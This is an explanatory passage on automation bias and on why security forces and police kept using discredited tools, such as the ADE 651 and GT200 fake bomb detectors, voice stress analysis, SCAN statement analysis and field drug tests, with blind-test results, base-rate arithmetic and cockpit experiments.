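# Automation bias and the persistence of discredited decision tools in security and policing

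## What is automation bias, and when is a tool discredited?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other available information. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, where the automated systems were right most of the time. Soldiers, police officers and investigators have sometimes relied on much less accurate tools, including bomb detectors that could not detect bombs, lie tests that did little better than guessing, and computer searches whose results were not reliable enough for the way they were used in criminal cases. People kept using a number of these tools after someone had tested them and reported the results.

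The ADE 651, a hand-held "bomb detector" made in Britain, is the plainest example. An AFP report in Arab News, *Worthless ‘bomb detectors’ putting Iraqi lives at risk*, describes an Iraqi soldier in 2012 walking past a line of cars at an entrance to Baghdad's Green Zone, the fortified government quarter. He was watching for a silver antenna on a plastic pistol grip to swing towards a car, which supposedly meant that the car held explosives or weapons. By then Britain had banned exports of the device to Iraq because tests had shown that its technology was unsuitable for finding bombs, and American forces and two Iraqi ministries had also reported that it did not work. Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi banned it only in July 2016, after a bombing in Baghdad killed almost 300 people. The New Arab's *Iraq's bogus bomb detectors finally banned after Baghdad blasts* (2016) reports that some checkpoints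 were still using it nearly two weeks after the attack.

One explanation is that the soldiers trusted the device. In *R -v- James McCormick*, Hone (2013), the London judge who sentenced the device's seller, remarked that soldiers in Iraq and elsewhere "believed in them", partly because of the seller's salesmanship and fraudulent claims. But an employee of the Iraqi interior ministry told The National, "We know it's not working", and added that they still had to use it. We therefore need to explain both how people can believe in a tool that has failed its tests and why people who don't believe in it keep using it. Automation bias could help explain the belief, but it does little to explain the ministry employee's case.

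### Automation bias and its neighbours

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two American psychologists, introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s in research connected with NASA. They were interested in how automated aids, which airlines had installed to reduce human error, seemed to be producing new errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the work, described two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output, either despite contradictory evidence or without checking other evidence at all. Some later experiments tried to find out whether people failed to look at the other evidence or looked and discounted it.

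In those experiments, participants in a simulated cockpit watched gauges while a computer aid alerted them when a gauge entered its red zone. Participants made an omission error if a gauge went red, the aid gave no alert and they did nothing. They made a commission error if the aid gave an alert and they pressed the button even though the gauge showed no problem. The experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right, so the correct response was clear.

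Roughly equivalent errors can occur at a checkpoint. A soldier makes an omission error by waving on a car with a suspiciously low back axle because the antenna didn't move. A soldier makes a commission error by continuing to hold a driver because the antenna swung, even though a thorough search found nothing. But soldiers have no infallible gauge to consult, so it is harder for an outsider to tell whether relying on the device was a lapse or the soldier had nothing else to go on.

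Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which is slack monitoring of a machine. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain that complacency occurs mainly when people have too much to do and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias concerns the decisions people make with an imperfect aid. They concluded that the two overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both occur in experts as well as novices.

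In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions, so it includes automation bias. Disuse is the neglect of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. For example, a guard who has answered the same false alarm all week stops answering. Ignoring a good alarm is a loss, but disuse would have been the correct response to the ADE 651. Abuse is the automation of a task by designers and managers without due regard for the effect on the people doing it, so they share some of the fault with the operator.

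Some recent writers use "automation bias" for nearly all misuse. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition is workable for systems that are usually right. But any reliance on a useless tool is over-reliance, so every soldier who followed the antenna would show automation bias by definition. The narrower sense requires evidence that the person had other information available and let the machine's output replace it.

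In that narrower sense, automation bias is a fault in how someone uses a tool, and it can occur even when the tool is excellent. For example, a pilot who stops checking a flight computer that is right 99 times in 100 is susceptible to it. Whether the tool deserves trust is a separate question that only testing can answer.

### What a test has to show

A hand-held detector needs a blind test, in which the operator does not know where the explosive is. An operator who knows can tip the antenna towards it without intending to. In a double-blind test, nobody present knows, so bystanders cannot reveal the location either.

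The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, published a double-blind evaluation of the MOLE, another British detector of the same general type. The testers put about 20 grams of C4, a military explosive, in a plastic film canister and checked the outside of the test materials for traces that might skew the result. The MOLE found the explosive in 6 of 20 trials. Random guessing, with a one-in-four chance each time, would find it in about 5, and would do at least as well as the MOLE in about 38 of 100 such tests. The MOLE would have needed at least 9 correct answers to make luck an unlikely explanation by the usual standard of 5 in 100. Twenty trials are too few to rule out a faint ability to detect explosives, but they are enough to show that the MOLE is not reliable enough to trust with people's lives.

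At a checkpoint the device has a different job. It gives a yes or a no for each car, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a signal where there is nothing to find. A false negative is a missing signal where there is something. How much a signal is worth depends on both kinds of error and also on the base rate, which is the share of the people or objects checked that really have the thing sought. The positive predictive value puts these together. It is the probability that a person or object the tool has flagged really is guilty, or really does contain a bomb:

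positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of guilty people the tool flags (its sensitivity), and f is the share of innocent people it flags (its false positive rate). The numerator represents the people rightly flagged, and the denominator represents everyone flagged.

Suppose that 1,000 cars pass a checkpoint and 10 of them carry bombs, which is far more than a real checkpoint would see but keeps the numbers whole. Suppose also that the antenna points at one car in five, whatever is inside. It will point at 2 of the 10 cars with bombs and 198 of the 990 without. The soldiers pull over these 200 cars, and 2 of them, or 1 percent, hold a bomb. Of the 800 cars they wave through, 8 hold a bomb, which is also 1 percent. If the antenna points at half the cars instead, it picks out 5 bombs in 500 cars, which is again 1 percent. A flagged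 car is no more likely to hold a bomb than any other car, because s and f in the formula are now equal and cancel, leaving b.

A claim of "accuracy" alone can mislead. With the same 1,000 cars, a detector that never signalled would be right about 990 of them, or 99 percent, but would miss every bomb. Catching every bomb isn't enough either, because a useless detector could do that by signalling at every car.

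An informative tool can still produce mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. The standard example is the polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical response while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a case in which a security agency tests 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators. The committee assumed an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though it thought polygraphs were highly unlikely to be that accurate in field screening. If the test were set to catch 16 of the 20 violators, it would also flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 honest employees, so someone who failed it would have about a 1 percent chance of being a violator.

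The useless antenna has the same predictive value, but the lie test is more informative. It raises the probability fivefold, from 0.2 percent to 1 percent, while the antenna leaves it at 1 percent, where it started. A predictive value means little unless it is compared with the base rate, and even a real improvement on the base rate may be far too small to justify ending a career.

A positive polygraph result is much more reliable where guilt is common. The National Research Council considered a less accurate test, rated 0.80 and set to catch half of those who lie. Among criminal suspects with an even chance of guilt, 81 percent of the people it flagged would be lying, compared with 0.4 percent in a workforce where one person in 1,000 was lying.

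### Three kinds of discredited tool

A test result therefore applies to a tool in a particular use and does not automatically apply to another. The National Research Council warned that anyone who thinks the polygraph works well enough in criminal investigations should not assume that this justifies using it for security screening. A tool is discredited when competent testing has shown that it is invalid for the use made of it. This can happen in quite different ways.

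Dowsing-type bomb detectors have no working principle. Hone described the ADE 651 as "crude plastic components with a disconnected antenna" and said it detected explosives no better than random chance. Psychologists who evaluate tests ask for both accuracy and construct validity, which the National Research Council explains as a theory of how and why the test works, with evidence for each step. These detectors have neither. Better training, a different threshold, or a stricter checkpoint procedure would not have helped, because nothing in the device responded to explosives.

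Some lie-detection methods seem less absurd at first. Voice stress analysis uses software to look for signs of stress in a speaker's voice. In statement analysis, an examiner reads a person's account for wording that supposedly indicates a lie. One can at least imagine how such methods might work. For example, lying might cause stress, which might then alter the voice. But every step in that reasoning has to be correct. The National Research Council pointed to weaknesses in the similar reasoning behind the polygraph, since the bodily signs of arousal vary considerably between people and people become aroused for reasons other than lying.

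Tools of this sort are discredited when they score near chance in competent tests. Police have also adopted methods that nobody had validated. Calling those methods discredited is a slight stretch, because no test had shown that they fail, but one can fairly reject the claim that their accuracy is proven.

The remaining tools, such as polygraph screening and face search, measure something real, but people use them to draw conclusions that the measurements cannot support. A face search compares a photograph with a database and returns a candidate list, which ranks possible matches for a person to check. If the police set it to return the 50 most similar faces, it will return 50 whether or not the wanted person is in the database, and at most one of those 50 people can be the right one. The list can be a useful lead, but an officer who treats the top candidate as an identification is assuming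 something the search did not establish.

People disagree about whether "discredited" is a fair word here. Some blame the user. They argue that the software worked as designed, and that condemning it because an officer skipped the follow-up work would throw away a tool that helps to solve crimes. Others reply that the software should be judged together with the people who use it. The National Research Council held that the validity of a polygraph, like that of an airport X-ray machine, depends on the operators' capabilities and training as well as the equipment. If ordinary officers with the usual training tend to treat a lead as a match, a test of the algorithm alone leaves out much of what can go wrong.

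Agencies also do not always settle what a tool is meant to do. The US Department of Energy screened employees at its weapons laboratories with a polygraph test for espionage and sabotage. Among the first 2,000 people tested, 85 showed reactions that called for more questioning, and examiners cleared all of them after they admitted minor infractions. Some program representatives took the 85 admissions as proof of high accuracy. Yet officials had repeatedly told the National Research Council committee that the program was meant to find serious breaches. By that standard all 85 were false positives, assuming none of them was hiding something worse. The committee had also heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction, so examiners might have obtained many admissions from people who showed no such reactions if they had questioned them just as hard.

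An agency can also defend a screening test without claiming that it detects much. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening might deter some would-be spies even if it identified few or none. Poor accuracy does not refute that defence, because deterrence depends on what employees believe about the polygraph. But a deterrent effect is no reason to believe a particular result. An agency that keeps the polygraph as a deterrent and then dismisses someone for failing it is using it as a detector again, which would harm the 1,600 honest employees in the worked example.

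## Which tools stayed in use after tests showed they did not work?

Hand-held bomb detectors were the worst of the tools that people kept using after a failed test. Two British companies sold the best-known models. James McCormick's ATSC made the ADE 651, and Gary Bolton's Global Technical made the GT200. Soldiers and guards carried them at checkpoints for years after scientists had opened them, tested them and published the results. Police have also kept using voice stress analysis, statement analysis and roadside drug tests despite poor results, although the evidence against each is of a different kind.

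### What was inside the bomb detectors

The ADE 651 and the GT200 looked similar. Each had a plastic handgrip, a hinged antenna and no battery. The operator inserted a card for the target substance, such as TNT, and walked past a car or person. Static electricity from the operator's body supposedly powered the device.

In January 2010 the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, to examine the inside of some of the ADE 651's cards. The BBC team had already found that the part of the device that supposedly read the cards was an empty box. *Placebo bomb detectors* (2010), a post on the computer security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes Kuhn's work. He softened the glue on a hotplate, cut the layers apart and found a paper sticker with a barcode. Under the paper was a coil of aluminium foil, the kind of tag that sets off shop-door alarms. He soaked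 the sticker in solvent overnight to check for a chip and found none. A shop till could deactivate the tag, but nobody could program it with other information, so a card for TNT could not differ in any useful way from a card for banknotes. A member of the BBC team found a tag with the same number under its barcode on sale goods in a British electrical shop.

BBC's *Businessman Gary Bolton jailed over fake bomb detectors* reports that one buyer X-rayed the GT200 and saw an empty box, and that a Home Office expert who examined the device in 2010 found no functioning parts. The Nation's *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors* reports that Thailand's national science agency later found two pieces of plastic inside and, in place of sensors, four pieces of black paper.

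According to Hone, an ADE device cost under $50 to make and sold for between $2,500 and $30,000. McCormick had modelled it on a failed American golf ball detector and sold more than 7,000.

The GT200's empty case was strong evidence against it, but Bolton replied that a lack of electronic parts did not mean the device failed to perform as specified. Some users similarly said that it worked, though they did not know how. A blind test can answer that defence because it measures whether the operator finds the explosive, regardless of how the device is supposed to work.

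### Four blind tests

| Device and place | Date | Trials | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOLE, United States | 2002 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| GT200, Thailand | February 2010 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| GT200, Britain | October 2010 | 24 | 2 | More than 2 |
| GT200, Mexico | October 2011 | 20 | 3 | 2.5 |

Thailand bought the GT200 after an earlier detector from the same maker, the MOLE, had failed a double-blind test. The National Institute of Justice's *Product Alert* reports that Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, carried out the test in Denver in 2002. The MOLE scored about what guessing would produce. A buyer who looked up the maker, Global Technical, could have learned of this failure. Thailand's air force bought its first GT200s in 2005, and the army followed with 757.

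Thailand tested the GT200 only after the scandal over the ADE 651 had broken in Britain. Prime Minister Abhisit Vejjajiva's government had the science ministry run the test. In each of 20 trials, testers put explosives in one of four boxes and an operator searched for them. Reuters' *THAILAND* (2010) reports that the operators chose correctly four times. Someone guessing would do at least that well in about 77 of 100 such tests. Abhisit announced the result on 16 February 2010, two days after the trials, and described it as no different from a random process.

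Michael Sutherland, a Cambridge scientist, ran the British test. Sniffex Questions (2013), a blog about fake detectors that reproduced a news report of Bolton's case, gives the result as two successes in 24 searches for TNT, worse than guessing. Bolton was invited but did not attend.

The Mexican test is the most informative because the same operators succeeded and failed under nearly the same conditions. Mexico's armed forces used the GT200 to look for drugs and ammunition as well as explosives. A former president of the Mexican Academy of Sciences had offered to supervise a test, but the army turned him down, saying its contract with the seller did not allow one. Then a judge in a criminal trial ordered the army to take part in one. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís ran the test in a disused ballroom with two army officers, both certified operators (*Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector*,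 2013). The sample was more than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets, which the army said it had originally found in the defendant's house by using a GT200 outside.

One officer placed eight cardboard boxes about six metres apart. Both officers signed a statement that the room, the boxes and the sample were suitable and that the GT200 should be able to find the sample. In the first stage, an officer hid the sample in full view of everyone, and his colleague searched for it with the device. The antenna turned towards the correct box four times out of four, a result that guessing would produce about once in 4,000 attempts.

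For the second stage, the physicists split everyone into two teams that never met. The hiding team tossed three coins to pick a box, put the sample in it and left the room by one door before the searching team came in by another. This time the operators found the sample in 3 of 20 searches. Someone guessing at random would do at least as well in about 46% of such tests. If the GT200 had been right even half the time, the chance of exactly three successes would have been about 1 in 1,000.

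As the searches went wrong, the officers said that they were tired, that the stairs had left one of them out of breath, that an envelope smelling of marijuana might have contaminated the boxes, and that the manual recommended using a dog as well. One thought that the device kept picking the box next to the right one, but the manual gave a margin of error of two metres, and the boxes were at least six metres apart. The first stage also counts against most of these explanations, since the officers had succeeded with the same boxes, sample and room when they knew where to look.

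The test had one flaw. After five searches the operator complained of extreme tiredness and suggested spreading the test over several days. The judge's orders required the physicists to finish in one day, so they had the two officers take turns instead. As a result the officers learned the running score before the end, which the physicists had wanted to avoid. Knowing the score may have affected the officers' confidence, but it could not have helped them identify the right box, because three coin tosses determined the box for each search.

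Across the American, Thai and Mexican tests, operators of Global Technical's two devices chose correctly in 13 of 60 trials. Guessing would produce 12.5 correct choices on average.

Sellers and users did not accept the test results. Global Technical said it was surprised by the Thai result, which it said contradicted other independent tests and its customers' experience. McCormick was still insisting that his devices worked when Hone sentenced him. In Isra News' *In praise of GT200 bomb detector*, a Thai sergeant who used the device rated it 70 to 80 percent effective and found the criticism confusing. In Isra News' *Army places full confidence in GT 200*, the commander of a Thai bomb disposal unit blamed the device's failures on mistakes by tired handlers. Neither man was drawing on searches in which the operator had no idea where to look, and the Mexican officers had also been fully confident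 before their test.

### How long the detectors stayed in use

British ministers made the *Export Control (Amendment) Order 2010* on 25 January 2010, soon after the BBC broadcast its findings, and it came into force two days later. The order banned the export of "electro-statically powered" explosives detectors only to Iraq and Afghanistan, where Britain had sent soldiers. British companies could still sell the same devices to Thailand, Mexico or Pakistan, although the Foreign Office reportedly planned to warn governments worldwide that they were useless.

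The criminal cases took another three years. A London jury convicted McCormick of fraud in April 2013. On 2 May, Hone gave him the maximum sentence of ten years and remarked that the devices were still in use in some places. Franz (2013) reported from the same court on 26 July that a second jury had found Bolton guilty by a majority of 11 to 1. Bolton received seven years in August.

In Iraq, Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi ordered police to stop using the ADE 651 six and a half years after the export ban. Reuters' *From Beirut to Baghdad, ‘useless’ bomb detectors guard against disaster* (2016) reported that the devices were still in use later that month in two provinces north of Baghdad. A police major in one province had received no written instruction to stop. A major in the other said that his men had hidden a handgun and a grenade in one of their own vehicles and that the device had missed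 them. A police captain at a checkpoint called it a "scarecrow" while a colleague beside him checked cars with one. Nouri al-Maliki, whose government had bought the devices, maintained that the first batches had worked and that later deliveries were fakes.

Thailand's case is better documented because so many officials defended the GT200 in public. Abhisit stopped further purchases but did not ban the devices that agencies already had. According to the Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out*, troops complained that relying on the readings put them in danger, and the army answered that the devices were better than no safeguard. In July 2012, more than two years after the test, army sources told the same newspaper that most of the 757 units were still in use as supporting equipment. *Thai army still uses fraudulent bomb-sniffing GT200 device* (Saiyasombut, 2012) collects commanders' statements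 from that month. The supreme commander said that he had seen the GT200 find explosives and that the buyers had tested it before the purchase. The defence minister, who had been the air force's chief of staff when it bought its first units, asked what else soldiers were supposed to use.

These statements do not always make clear who was still using the GT200. General Prayuth Chan-ocha, then the army chief, told one newspaper that the army region covering the south had put its GT200s into storage because they were unsafe. In another report published a day later, he said the device was "still effective" and that other forces were using it. *Thai army reaffirms usage of GT200-dowsing rod for bomb detection* (Saiyasombut, 2012) describes both accounts. AFP's *Man jailed for fake bomb detectors* reports that the court in London heard in August 2013 that Thailand was still using the device, so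 its use continued for at least about three and a half years after the Thai test.

When the Thai army eventually sued the distributor of the GT200, it argued that the device was worthless. It paid the national science agency 7.57 million baht, or 10,000 baht a unit, to test all 757 devices and cut them open. The agency did this in two batches, in September 2021 and May 2022. An opposition member of parliament asked why the army was paying to learn what it already knew. A defence ministry spokesman replied that the attorney-general's office had advised gathering evidence for the court, according to The Nation's *NSTDA explains its THB7.57m test fee for bogus GT-200 bomb detectors* (2022).

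There is less evidence from Pakistan. In January 2010 the newspaper Dawn reported that the Airport Security Force was still using the ADE 651 at Karachi's international airport despite the British warnings. A senior official there denied that the device was an ADE 651 and said the force had designed it, but colleagues conceded that it worked on the same principle. *This Fake Bomb Detector Is Blamed for Hundreds of Deaths* (The Intercept, 2015) describes a guard at the same airport in 2014 waving what the reporter identified as an ADE 651 along the doors of the reporter's car. Whether or not the device was an ADE 651, the airport was still using a swinging antenna to look for bombs at least four years after the warnings.

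The Intercept mentions reports that the devices were also used at hotels in the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015, around the time a Russian airliner that had taken off from the city was probably bombed. In 2016 Reuters correspondents saw similar devices at a checkpoint near a tunnel into Sinai, outside a hotel in Damascus and on the approach to Lebanon's parliament in Beirut. The Egyptian soldier at the tunnel was also searching cars thoroughly, so the device may have done little harm there. In Beirut a guard let a small truck through when the device's antenna did not move.

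Some buyers did not keep using the devices. The United Nations peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon bought four ADE 651s, quickly found that none of them worked and never relied on them. A Mexican interior ministry official said after Bolton's conviction that Mexico had stopped using its GT200s.

### Missed bombs and wrongful detentions

Hone accepted that nobody could prove the ADE 651 had caused a particular death, partly because Iraqi checkpoints had other detection equipment. But he was satisfied that it had promoted a false sense of security and in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries. The inspector general of Iraq's interior ministry linked that false sense of security to hundreds of deaths. That number is hard to check, because the device caused a death only if soldiers would otherwise have found the bomb, for example by opening the boot.

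In October 2009, security forces in the southern Thai town of Sungai Kolok used a GT200 to check a car and declared it free of explosives. The car then blew up, killing one person and injuring at least 20. Two weeks later, a motorcycle bomb went off in Yala province after another negative scan. Thai PBS World's *GT200* says these two attacks turned Thai opinion against the device, which until then had a reputation for finding bombs in the south.

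False alarms from the GT200 also did harm. In southern Thailand, where the army was fighting a separatist insurgency, soldiers pointed the device at people as well as vehicles, on the theory that it could find traces of explosives or gunpowder on their bodies. In Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2010), the organisation's Asia director described Muslim men standing shirtless at the roadside while soldiers screened them. Lawyers in a local network estimated that since 2007 the security forces had arrested about one in ten suspected insurgents on the basis of a GT200 reading.

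Justice ministry officials said that courts could not accept such a reading as evidence, but the army treated it as sufficient grounds for detention under an emergency decree. The decree let the army hold a suspect for an initial 30 days in an informal place of detention, without effective judicial oversight or immediate access to a lawyer. Human Rights Watch reported that many of the people whom the device implicated were then tortured. Because a positive reading provided no information about the person being tested, these arrests were no better founded than picking men out of the line at random.

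In Mexico the readings reached the courts. Soldiers and police used them to justify searching houses and detaining people, and the military operators testified about how the device supposedly worked. Mochán wrote a critique of that explanation for one trial, and the defence in another trial used the critique to free a man accused of drug trafficking.

### Voice stress analysis

Voice stress analysis failed less completely. Kelly Damphousse and colleagues tested it for the National Institute of Justice and reported the results in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (2007). They asked 319 recent arrestees in a jail in Oklahoma County whether they had recently used marijuana, cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP, then compared the answers with urine tests. The urine tests gave them an independent way to know who was lying, which studies of lie detection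 in real cases usually lack.

Researchers ran two commercial programs, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer and Layered Voice Analysis, on arrestees' answers about their drug use. On average, the programs flagged 15 percent of the arrestees who had lied and 8.5 percent of those who had told the truth. The researchers put overall accuracy at about 50 percent, giving equal weight to liars and truth-tellers. A program that ignored the voice and labeled one answer in ten a lie at random would also have scored 50 percent. For an investigator, the missed lies are a more serious problem than the false flags, since the programs failed to flag 85 percent of the liars.

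The study also found some evidence in favour of the technique. Only 14 percent of these arrestees lied about recent drug use, compared with 40 percent in earlier research at the same jail without voice stress analysis. The researchers suggested that people are more honest when they think a machine will catch them. The comparison is suggestive but weak, because arrestees were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of interview and the groups may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, it depends on the arrestees' belief in the software, so a convincing fake would have the same effect.

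The maker of the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer objects that its product needs real jeopardy, meaning that the speaker must fear the consequences of being caught. Researchers in the jail study had promised the arrestees confidentiality, so the arrestees risked much less than a suspect in an interrogation. This limits what the study can prove, but it is not evidence that the software works better when the stakes are higher, and an innocent suspect in an interrogation also has a great deal to fear. The maker prefers to cite cases in which a suspect confessed after failing the test. But a failed test gives officers a reason to press harder, and these cases leave out innocent people who failed and did not confess.

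Police kept using voice stress analysis long after 2007, and departments in California have used it in recent years. Throughout that time the makers could cite many customers, which is evidence that the software sold well but not that it worked.

### Scientific Content Analysis

Scientific Content Analysis, or SCAN, is the best-known form of statement analysis. Avinoam Sapir, a former polygraph examiner in the Israeli police, developed it and has taught it to investigators in many countries. The examiner asks a suspect or witness to write down what happened, then looks for supposed signs of deception such as a missing "I", a change in the word used for a person, or events out of order. A truthful account is also supposed to spend about 20 percent of its length on what led up to the event, 50 percent on the event and 30 percent on what followed.

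In *Does the Truth Come Out in the Writing?* (2012), Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher had truth-tellers write about what they had done in the previous half hour and liars make up a story. SCAN did not separate the two groups better than chance. In a larger 2016 study, Glynis Bogaard and colleagues asked 117 people to write one true and one false account of a recent unpleasant event. Scores on 11 SCAN criteria again did not distinguish the true accounts from the false ones better than chance.

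Defenders can cite an older study by Lawrence Driscoll (1994), in which SCAN did well on statements by suspects in real investigations. Driscoll could not be certain which suspects had lied, whereas the later experimenters knew which statements were false. But students writing about a bad day are under less pressure than a murder suspect. As with voice stress analysis, the method might still work in serious cases, but nobody has shown that it does.

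In 2019, Ken Armstrong and Christian Sheckler, writing for ProPublica and the South Bend Tribune, found that American police agencies were still paying for SCAN training, seven years after the first of these two experiments and three years after the second.

### Roadside drug tests

Colour-change drug tests differ from the other tools because they rely on a real chemical reaction. An officer drops a suspicious substance into a pouch of chemicals and watches for a change of colour. The common test for cocaine uses cobalt thiocyanate, which turns blue with cocaine but also with dozens of other compounds, including some in ordinary medicines and household products. A blue result is therefore a reason to send the sample to a laboratory, and the US Department of Justice warned in the 1970s that such kits should not be used as evidence.

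Ryan Gabrielson and Topher Sanders gathered some of the error figures for ProPublica in 2016. When the authorities in Las Vegas re-examined a sample of cocaine field tests from 2010 to 2013, 33 percent were false positives. In Florida's state laboratories, 21 percent of the evidence that police listed as methamphetamine was something else, and half of that was not an illegal drug. The Florida figure covers everything police identified as methamphetamine, so it may include some mistakes that did not come from a field test kit.

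These figures are the share of positive results that were wrong, so they rise where drugs are rare. In an extreme example from 2024, New York City's Department of Investigation sent a laboratory 71 items from the city's jails that had tested positive on field kits. Jail staff had tested the items mostly because they suspected that the mail contained fentanyl. The laboratory found no fentanyl in about 85 percent of them.

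The manufacturers reply that they sell the kits for preliminary screening and instruct users to confirm positive results in a laboratory. That is a sound defence of the product, but the laboratory result often came too late to prevent a guilty plea. In Houston, Gabrielson and Sanders counted 212 people who pleaded guilty to drug possession between 2004 and 2015 after a positive field test, and whose samples the laboratory later found to contain no illegal drug. Many pleaded within days of their arrest because it was the quickest way out of jail.

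## Does research on automation bias explain trust in a bad tool?

Most experiments on automation bias have used aids that were right nearly all the time, whereas the ADE 651 did no better than guessing. The experiments are good evidence that people check less when they have a reliable aid, but weaker evidence about why soldiers trusted a useless one, because people often stop relying on an aid once they have seen it fail.

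### Pilots and students in simulated cockpits

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the simulated flights, which used displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

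The pilots' stated views were therefore a poor guide to their behaviour, which is a reason for caution when soldiers or police officers say in interviews how much they rely on a device. But all of these pilots had the automated alert, so the experiment could not show how they would have performed without it. In an earlier simulation that did compare equipment, 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists, according to Aviation Today.

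*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Eighty students each worked alone through eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges. The joystick task was continuous and took most of their attention. Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six. The averages below come from Skitka's report to NASA.

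| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce, while the students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. All but one followed at least one wrong instruction, and 23 percent followed all six.

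Even so, students did better overall with the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses over the 88 events where it was right (0.13 per event) and about 6 fewer over the 12 events where it was wrong (0.52 per event). If people relied just as heavily on a less accurate aid, it would have to be right about 80 percent of the time before they did better with it than without it. The exact figure applies only to this task, but it shows roughly how quickly over-reliance becomes harmful as an aid gets less accurate.

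On average, the students estimated that 82 percent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the real figure was 94 percent. Students who thought it gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors of both kinds. Skitka's text describes this result the other way round, as if the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the question measured how often they thought it had failed. The correlation could mean that noticing an aid's mistakes makes people more careful, or that careful people notice more mistakes.

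Skitka then tested whether people who follow a wrong instruction fail to look at the gauges or look and discount them. Two hundred students answered written problems about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant. In each problem the computer and the gauges disagreed, and the students knew how reliable each source was. In some versions the computer was right only 50 percent of the time. The students did not prefer the computer overall, and their choices shifted towards whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator came from failing to check the gauges.

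The students did show a different bias, towards action. If one source indicated that they should stop the car or shut down the reactor and the other showed no problem, they tended to favour the first, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the car problem, this preference disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous part of town. A soldier at a checkpoint faces a similar choice when an antenna swings towards a car that otherwise looks normal, and searching one more car usually takes little effort.

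The written problems were much easier than monitoring a cockpit, because the students had both readings in front of them and didn't have to hold a joystick steady. Still, their answers suggest that people would not follow a detector they knew was right half the time if they had better information.

### How people come to check less

In their review of automation research, Parasuraman and Manzey explained these errors by the way people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks cannot watch all of them closely. When an aid takes over one, the person at first checks it against the raw information, such as the gauges. But checking takes effort, and it turns up nothing because the aid keeps being right. The person comes to trust the aid, looks at the gauges less often and gives more attention to other work. When nothing bad happens, the person trusts the aid even more.

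Eventually the aid fails. If it misses a fault, the person, who is looking elsewhere, misses it too and makes an omission error. If it raises a false alert, the person acts on it without checking and makes a commission error. Some people look at information that contradicts the aid but fail to take it in. A person who notices a failure can also come to trust the aid less and go back to checking.

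Checking an aid less is sometimes reasonable. If the aid is right 99 times in 100 and another task is urgent, it makes sense to attend to the other task. It is a mistake to check less than is justified by the aid's failure rate and the harm a failure would cause. This is hard for the person using the aid to judge, because someone who has stopped checking also stops learning how often the aid fails.

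Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not remove these errors, since experts make them too. This is plausible because a pilot who has seen thousands of correct alerts has had far more opportunity to learn to trust them than a student who has seen a few dozen.

Part of this account fits a checkpoint well. A soldier has to watch the queue, the drivers and the road while deciding which cars to search, and a device that seems to take over that decision frees attention for the other tasks. But in this account, trust comes from experience with an aid that works, or at least appears to.

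### Airport screeners, the public and cadets

Airport security screeners do a job quite like the soldier's, but their aid does detect explosives. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes automated systems that highlight areas of a bag's X-ray image that could contain explosives. Several countries have introduced them so that passengers can leave personal electronics in their bags.

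CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes an experiment in which 122 screeners worked with such a system on simulated X-ray images. The screeners were confident where they did well on their own, and the system helped only a little there. A system that was good at telling explosives from harmless items helped a great deal where they did worse and were less confident.

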